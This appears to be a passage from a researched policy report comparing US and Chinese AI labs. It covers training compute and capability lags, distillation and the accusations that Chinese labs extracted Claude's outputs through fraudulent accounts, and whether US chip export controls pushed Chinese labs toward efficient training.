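One comparison at equal compute favours the Chinese side. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking came out 11 days apart in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that each took just under 5e24 FLOP to train. Alibaba's model scored 145.3 on the ECI, and OpenAI's scored 139.6. However, OpenAI had good reason to keep its best methods out of a model that anyone can inspect, so the comparison is weak evidence about its closed models.

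### Copying methods

A lab can learn its rivals' methods by reading their papers, hiring their researchers, or inferring how their released products work. Knowing that something is possible also helps other labs decide where to put their effort.

Epoch AI's best-documented example is RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of seeing the results of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute but was less accurate, scoring 80% on a standard measure of structural similarity compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Copying was faster with reasoning models. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute.

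Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold gap, partly because copying takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. At 13.5-fold yearly growth, the leader's effective compute would nearly double by then. US labs can copy too, and copying hasn't freed MiniMax and Zhipu from doing their own research, since both spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

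Copying matters to the calculation, though, because the 14-month lag assumes Chinese labs already have methods as good as the best US ones. If their methods were six months out of date, the expected lag would be 16 months. Copying in both directions helps explain why methods stay roughly equal, but it can't also explain the fourfold saving beyond that.

### What distillation can save

Distillation favours the follower because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. A US lab may use a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning before its model finds good ways to solve hard problems. A rival can then train on that model's solutions without repeating the search.

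In the original technique, the student model learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies don't reveal those probabilities to customers, so rivals can only train on the text the model writes, which Interconnects prefers to call synthetic data.

DeepSeek demonstrated this in 2025 by using R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says DeepSeek fine-tuned the smaller models on text R1 generated, although Epoch AI describes the experiment as using R1's full probabilities. Using only text makes the result more relevant, because a rival could do the same with a commercial model.

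The table below gives Epoch AI's figures for two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and one science test, GPQA. The compute column is based on the usual formula and the assumption that Alibaba trained every size on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-parameter version.

| Model | Pre-training FLOP | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3e24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
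| Qwen 32B, distilled | 3.5e24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 1.5e24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7.6e23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.6e23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter model on them took less than 0.03% of the compute used to pre-train it. Epoch AI finds that reaching the same score without distillation takes several times more pre-training compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH.

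The savings depend on the test because the students learned how to reason from R1's text but couldn't learn much of the knowledge that a larger model stores. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 on MATH with less than a quarter of R1's compute, but it was 22 points behind on GPQA. The smallest model did only slightly better on GPQA than random guessing (25%).

Broader evidence suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed for training several-fold at most. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation alone.

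Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but Epoch AI puts GPT-5 mini 5.8 points lower on the ECI, which is about five months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Chinese labs that distil OpenAI's models also don't have the full access to them that OpenAI has.

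### The accusations

US labs have accused nearly every leading Chinese developer of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts to the labs through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

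Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of collecting Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Of the other summer counts below, Moonshot's comes from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and DeepSeek's from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), both news reports on the Anthropic document. The token estimates assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Interconnects uses.

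| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | 13 million | 130 to 330 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12 million | 120 to 300 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 230 to 580 billion |
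| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

Most of Alibaba's exchanges came too late to be used in training Qwen3.5-Plus, which it released in February 2026. If Alibaba trained it on Claude's outputs, it must have used earlier exchanges that the total doesn't include.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of sending some Kimi users' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that one such case involved nearly 300,000 requests. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, didn't respond. Liu (2026) had asked the three accused labs for comment in February for *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* but quoted no replies.

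China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US lab Thinking Machines also used data from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit rivals from training on their models' outputs.

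The dispute over whether Moonshot distilled a Claude model to train K3 is mostly about dates. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on July 1. scaling01 counts 37 days between the two launches. Neither period is long enough to pre-train a model of K3's size, though the longer one might allow some fine-tuning. The employee's argument also doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been using since at least February. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation that September.

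### How much the data helped

Anthropic claims that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from US models. In its September report, it adds that distillation gave a significant improvement in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. Anthropic doesn't say how large the improvement was, and it has a commercial interest in the claim. Just Security also argues that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent efficiency.

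Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, is more sceptical. In February 2026, he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the data collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since it was many times larger than the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, but he didn't consider it crucial to the two companies' abilities. He may have been slightly too dismissive of DeepSeek's exchanges, because DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 used only about 4 billion tokens. But the models trained on those tokens were much weaker than a flagship model that already reasons well.

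Lambert doubts the importance of distillation mainly because of reinforcement learning. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation has become less important as labs have expanded reinforcement learning. Most of the training text in reinforcement learning has to come from the model's own attempts, and generating it takes up most of the compute. Claude's outputs can help a model start on a new kind of task, but they can't replace this practice. Lambert also notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

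*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that synthetic data from frontier models is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but says it is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to these models would set labs back only temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own data.

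scaling01 suggests a way to test for distillation. US models refuse many questions about hacking and dangerous biology, so a lab that relies on their answers should produce a model that is unusually weak in those fields. The blog points out that GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, although Z.ai's coding results put it close to Opus 4.8. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber tasks and six months behind overall, which is the opposite of the predicted pattern. Tuning a model to popular coding benchmarks would also make it look weak in cyber tasks by comparison, so the test can't easily separate the two explanations.

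Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. This roughly matches the saving left over in the calculation, but the match is weak evidence because both numbers are very rough and other factors could explain the saving.

### How much of the saving is a measurement error?

If benchmarks overstate Chinese models' capabilities, the true capability lag is longer and closer to the compute lag. Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are, and distilled models may be especially prone to this. A true lag of ten months would correspond to a factor of 8.8 and cut the unexplained saving from 4.4 to 2.3.

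Part of the compute gap may also come from US training runs that used a lot of compute for little gain in capability. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 scores higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-R1 scores slightly higher than Grok-3, which used almost 90 times as much compute. This is probably because R1 reasons before answering and the tested version of Grok-3 didn't. Chinese labs therefore look more efficient when compared with xAI than with OpenAI.

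Alibaba's capability lag may be no shorter than its compute would predict. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max is 1.5e25 FLOP, so GPT-5 used 4.4 times as much. If the two companies' methods were equally efficient, that ratio would imply a lag of seven months. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking got almost the same ECI score as Qwen3-Max with less than a third of the compute, and that difference still needs explaining.

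Unreleased US models use compute but don't appear in capability rankings until their release. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training their next models and were holding them back. If so, the real capability lag at that time was longer than the lag measured from public scores.

Finally, the Chinese compute figures mostly leave out reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning added 40% to K3's total, the upper end of a rough estimate, Grok 4's compute would be 16 times K3's instead of 23 times. Adding 40% to the Chinese side of the 20-fold example and using a ten-month lag would leave a factor of only 1.6 to explain. Both corrections are guesses, but they show that distillation doesn't have to account for a factor of four.

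### What each view predicts

Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most for competing at the frontier and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It is less sure about the longer run. US labs could also pull ahead without a larger compute advantage if they use their best models to speed up their research.

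K3 is poor evidence that compute doesn't matter, because Moonshot probably trained it with about seven times as much compute as K2. Still, some have interpreted Chinese successes as a sign that compute matters less than US labs assumed, an idea that spread after R1 and returned with K3. Axios, for example, wrote that K3 challenges the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ever-larger data centers.

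If compute is decisive, a growing compute gap should lengthen the capability lag. Before 2025, the compute ratio was growing by 23% to 66% a year. With equal methods, that should add 1 to 2.5 months to the lag each year, or 3 to 7 months between 2023 and 2026. The ECI lag has hardly changed in that time, which is some evidence that compute matters less. But individual estimates of the lag vary by several months, and an increase in distillation could have hidden the effect.

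If compute matters much less, a Chinese lab should eventually take the overall lead without first closing the compute gap. scaling01's trend lines from July 2026 show Chinese models overtaking US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Epoch AI argues that only new inventions could let a lab with less compute overtake the leader, since copying and distillation mainly help it catch up. Interconnects disagrees about distillation and points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well.

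The views differ most clearly on what would happen if US labs stopped distillation. If distillation provides the whole fourfold saving, losing it would eventually add about six months to the lag. Lambert and the other sceptics expect a much smaller and mostly temporary effect. US labs have already made their models harder to copy, but the effect may be hard to isolate because the United States has also made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips abroad.

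## Did export controls cause the turn to efficient training?

Export controls probably pushed Chinese labs somewhat towards efficient training, but the evidence that they caused the shift is weak. The methods that save the most compute are also useful on unrestricted chips, and US companies use several of them. Compute is expensive, so labs everywhere have a reason to save it even without export controls.

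The debate often mixes up three questions: whether the controls changed how Chinese labs train models, whether they slowed those labs, and whether they served US aims. A lab can respond to a chip shortage with clever engineering and still make less progress than it would have with more chips.

### The case that scarcity led to innovation

Export controls made computing power scarcer in China, which gave Chinese labs more reason to improve their methods instead of building larger clusters. The boldest version of this argument is that the new methods helped the labs more than the missing chips hurt them. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be accelerating China's progress in AI by leading its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

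Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said they gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a 'failure'* (2025) takes the remark to be about companies like Huawei, so the remark is better evidence of his views on Chinese chips than on Chinese training methods. Huang also has a financial interest in opposing the controls, since Nvidia had just written off $5.5 billion of inventory because of the H20 licence requirement.

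The best evidence for the claim comes from DeepSeek, which wrote special software to work around slow links between its H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models out of limited resources. He said this half a year before V3 came out, so he wasn't responding to the later argument over V3's cost.

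Other parts of the interview fit the claim less well. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the international leaders because their model structures and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. By his estimate, almost two years after the first rule, labs with plenty of chips were about four times as efficient as labs under the controls. He described DeepSeek's work as an attempt to close that gap.

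Liang didn't mention chips when he described the origin of latent attention, the design that shrinks a model's cache. He said a young researcher who had been studying how attention methods evolved wanted to design an alternative, and a team then spent months getting it to work. He also said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without approval. This suggests that the lab had enough chips not to ration them for small experiments, though it may have rationed them for large ones.

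Reported training costs make the savings look larger than they are. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source 'Kimi K2 Thinking' AI with a trillion parameters* (2025) relays a claim that K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, and contrasts it with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars US companies spend developing and training models. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation on H800s, K2's pre-training alone would have cost about $4.8 million. The reported figure therefore probably covers one training run, while the US figures also include other development costs.

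### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports the controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He estimated that better methods and hardware were together cutting the cost of a given level of ability by about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less by January 2025. He thought V3 was worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, so it could have cost eight times less than they did and still have been on trend.

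Amodei's own dates imply a somewhat smaller reduction. He describes V3 as close to US models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Including the factor of two for quality, V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper to train than those models. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3's $5.6 million.

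So V3 could have cost somewhat more than the trend predicts, or as little as half as much. The factor of two for quality is Amodei's judgement about a competitor's model, and without it V3 would look better. Even so, the calculation leaves a much smaller cost gap to attribute to the controls than a comparison of $6 million with billions does.

Even if DeepSeek's progress was ordinary, it might have fallen behind the trend if a chip shortage hadn't pushed it to find savings. But Amodei also argues that DeepSeek wasn't much shorter of chips than US companies were. He cites reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. He guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had, and concludes that the controls "were not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations.

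That second argument depends on an unconfirmed figure of 50,000 Hopper chips. According to the purported transcript of Liang's 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek had only about 20,000 H-series equivalents in May 2026, most of them recently acquired. If that is right, DeepSeek had far fewer chips in early 2025 than Amodei thought. The two figures may also measure different things. An H20 does less than a sixth of an H100's arithmetic, so if many of the 50,000 were H20s, they could have had far less computing power than 50,000 H100s.

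### Other replies

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim make three arguments against the claim that export controls backfired. First, every lab tries to get more out of a fixed budget, including US labs that release small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Over a 12-year period that mostly preceded the controls, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Second, a compute shortage may encourage labs to be more efficient, but it also limits the experiments through which they learn how. Third, the controls hadn't yet had time to work, because DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on H800s.

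DeepSeek's A100 cluster weakens the claim that scarcity forced it to train a small model. At V3's utilisation of 35%, 10,000 A100s could have done V3's pre-training in about 35 days, or a run ten times as large in a year. Not all of them were free, because DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments, and the A100 doesn't support the kind of 8-bit training V3 used. But DeepSeek could still have used more compute for V3 than it did.

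Lin and Heim even suggest that DeepSeek's early access to chips may explain its efficiency gains. They point out that if having less compute led to better innovation, the poorest start-ups would lead the field. This is a fair objection to the claim that less compute always leads to more innovation, but a lab might still innovate most when it has enough compute to test ideas but not enough to solve its problems by scaling up.

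McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, supports the controls but rates Chinese research more highly than most supporters do. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent and algorithmic innovation. In his view, this makes the controls more important, because computing power is the only advantage the United States has left.

### Which methods depended on restricted chips?

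If export controls caused the turn to efficient training, the efficiency methods should have appeared after the controls began to constrain Chinese developers, and they should be less useful on unrestricted hardware. Most of the main methods fail at least one of these tests.

| Method | Origin | Value on unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google, before the first controls | High; several US labs use it |
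| Many small experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | High; saves operations on any chip |
| Muon | Keller Jordan and collaborators in the United States | High; saves operations on any chip |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia built support into the H100 | High; Meta used it for Llama 4 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | High, mainly for serving users |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | DeepSeek's version dates from V3, December 2024 | Positive, but lower with faster links |

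Only the last row is closely tied to the hardware, and even its connection to the export controls is weaker than it seems. The export limit slowed the H800's links to other chips in the same machine, but much of DeepSeek's software dealt with traffic between machines, which travels over a separate, slower network. A lab with H100s would have had the same problem, though probably a less severe one.

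The timing also weakens the claim. DeepSeek published its design with many small experts in January 2024, about three months after the United States announced the rule that ended H800 sales, so the research very likely began while Chinese labs could still buy those chips. DeepSeek may have been preparing for tighter rules, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

Nvidia's H20 chip has slow arithmetic and ample memory, which could have given labs a stronger reason to use sparse models. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) concludes, based partly on traces in Tencent's published code, that the company trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. But the H20 came too late to have inspired DeepSeek's design.

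DeepSeek didn't develop most of the methods it used in V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 listed for V3, and even that share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek was especially good at combining many methods in one large training run, and the controls could have encouraged that even if they didn't inspire the methods.

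### What other labs did

Chinese labs under the same export controls behaved very differently in 2024. ByteDance probably used more than seven times as much compute for Doubao-pro as DeepSeek did for V3. Alibaba's flagship was still a dense model that September. Liang's interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama. If the controls were the main cause of efficient training, DeepSeek shouldn't have been such an exception almost two years after the controls began.

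Alibaba and Zhipu released large mixture-of-experts models in 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how well the design worked. They could have been responding to DeepSeek's success, to a worsening chip shortage, or to both. The timing fits either explanation, because the H800 stockpile was ageing during the same months.

The French company Mistral had much less compute than OpenAI but could buy any chip Nvidia sold. It released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts, in December 2023, a month before DeepSeek published its finer-grained design. A limited budget was apparently enough reason to train a sparse model. Mistral's choice doesn't explain why DeepSeek went further, with many more experts and 8-bit training.

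Companies with plenty of chips also saved compute, as Google did with its sparse Gemini models and OpenAI very likely did with GPT-5. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan gave three reasons why Chinese labs have less compute and focus on efficiency: the controls, weaker domestic chips, and far less capital than their US rivals. The gap in capital would exist even without the controls.

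Kimi K3 is the closest we have to a test of what a Chinese lab does with more compute. Moonshot probably trained it with about seven times as much compute as K2, and says it made its methods more efficient at the same time.

Amodei predicted that labs would do this. In his view, a method that doubles efficiency makes each chip more productive, so companies spend the gain on better models and often increase their budgets too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that K3 had no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models after accounting for its token use and speed. Moonshot seems to have used its extra efficiency to build a stronger model rather than a cheap one. But K3 isn't a clean test, because Moonshot was still subject to the controls and hasn't disclosed how many chips it had.

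### What the empirical research measured

The study closest to this question is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Its relevant parts are one on software and one on research papers.

For the first part, the researchers counted how often developers copied, or "forked", software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the five weeks before and after four US policy events. Three were chip controls, and the fourth was the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. After the events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The Chinese increase is about one extra fork per project every seven weeks.

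Jin and colleagues used a crude classification that assigned every fork made up to hour 17 of the day to China and the rest to the United States, which gives China 18 of the 24 hours. If they used universal time, as GitHub's event records do, the Chinese group also includes forks from most of the European working day. One of the four windows, after the December 2024 controls, overlaps with the release of DeepSeek-V3, which could have increased interest in language models by itself. Copying a project also isn't evidence that anyone trained a model more efficiently.

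Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to limited resources: compression, efficient fine-tuning, efficient serving, training compute, memory, and running models on small devices. They tracked how the difference between the Chinese and US counts changed after the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls, and report that China's relative emphasis on such work increased.

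But the study compared numbers of contributions instead of shares. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. If only China's total output doubles, with the same mix of topics, it publishes 200 efficiency papers and the difference grows by 100, although its researchers haven't changed their priorities. China's AI research output did grow sharply relative to that of the United States. The study also doesn't highlight growth in work on training compute. It highlights efficient fine-tuning, serving, compression and running models on small devices, which mostly concern using or adapting finished models.

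Jin and colleagues report associations and don't claim that the controls caused the changes. A better test would compare the share of Chinese research devoted to training efficiency with the share in other countries that have little compute but face no controls.

Research on earlier restrictions gives mixed results. CEPA, a think tank, cites a study which found that, between 2007 and 2019, controls on technology with military uses led Chinese manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". But when the United States put Chinese firms on its Entity List, their patents fell in both number and quality. Neither result is about AI training, where a new method can be useful without a patent and rivals can copy it within months.

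### Did the controls slow Chinese labs?

The controls backfired only if the efficiency gains they caused outweighed the compute they took away. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the sanctions. It says this is because they lack easy access to the most cost-effective chips, but doesn't show how it got the number. In a separate note about domestic chips, it compares Huawei's systems with Nvidia's and suggests that Huawei's cost roughly twice as much to manufacture.

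Taken at face value, the estimate means that a Chinese lab gets about 63% as much compute for its money. To compensate, improvements caused by the controls would have to make training at least 1.6 times as efficient. DeepSeek's sparse model needed only 40% of the compute of its dense one. This 2.5-fold improvement would be enough if the controls had caused all of it, but the evidence on timing and on other labs suggests that they caused at most a small part.

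DeepSeek also published the method, so US labs can use it. An improvement prompted by export controls can therefore help Chinese labs without bringing them closer to the frontier.

The cost estimate can also be converted into a rough delay. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of the expected capability lag, a lab with 1.6 times less compute falls about two months behind. The AI Futures Project also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies in 2025. Together, the two effects amount to 6.4 times less compute, or a lag of about eight and a half months.

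How much of that lag the controls caused depends on why Chinese companies spend less. If they would have spent just as little without the controls, the controls caused about two months of it. If they would have matched US spending, as the more ambitious reading of McGuire's argument implies, the controls caused all eight and a half months. This calculation assumes the labs could buy all the chips they wanted at the higher price. Liang complained in 2024 that chips were unavailable, and an average price understates the damage to a lab in that position.

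The delay may also understate the harm to experiments and deployment, where RAND expects the controls to matter most. According to Epoch AI, the head of Zhipu, Tang Jie, has said the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. Zhipu is on the Entity List, so he may be describing its own position more than that of ByteDance or Moonshot.

However, experiments may need less compute than this argument assumes. Barnett estimated the compute used in the original research behind each of the 36 innovations and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

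Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the work of checking that a method still helps at large scale, which is probably where a chip shortage hurts most. The compute requirements are also growing. He projects that a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 1e24 FLOP of experiments, or about a month on those chips at 35% utilisation. DeepSeek could manage that, but each such project would take up a noticeable share of the compute at a lab with 20,000 chips and only a minor share of OpenAI's.

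### Did they serve US aims?

The controls could have made Chinese labs more efficient, slowed them down overall, and still been a mistake for the United States. The claim that the controls sped up Chinese AI overall is much harder to reconcile with Liang's statement that chip bans were his main problem, unless he misjudged what was good for his company.

The controls have probably helped keep the largest training runs out of China's reach since 2025, but they have failed to stop Chinese labs from producing competitive models. Whether they served US aims depends on which of these was the goal. Officials designed the 2022 rule partly because they had followed research on scaling laws and expected larger training runs to produce better models, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*.

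The costs to American companies are easier to measure. Fortune reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% over about four years. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, cited by CEPA, found that the controls reduced US companies' market value by $130 billion. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, accepts controls on sales to the Chinese military but considers cutting US companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

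The restrictions may also have a less direct drawback. Jin and colleagues argue that they make open models more valuable to China, because nobody can cut off access to a model that users run themselves. US researchers now use Chinese open models widely, and some US firms have moved work to them to save money. But Chinese labs had other reasons to publish their models. Liang said in 2024 that openness attracted talented people and earned DeepSeek respect.

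Amodei thinks the controls could never have stopped a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He sees their purpose as keeping China from getting millions, which is how many he expected the most advanced AI systems of 2026 and 2027 to require. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies together already have access to millions, counting chips abroad. But no single lab is known to have that many.
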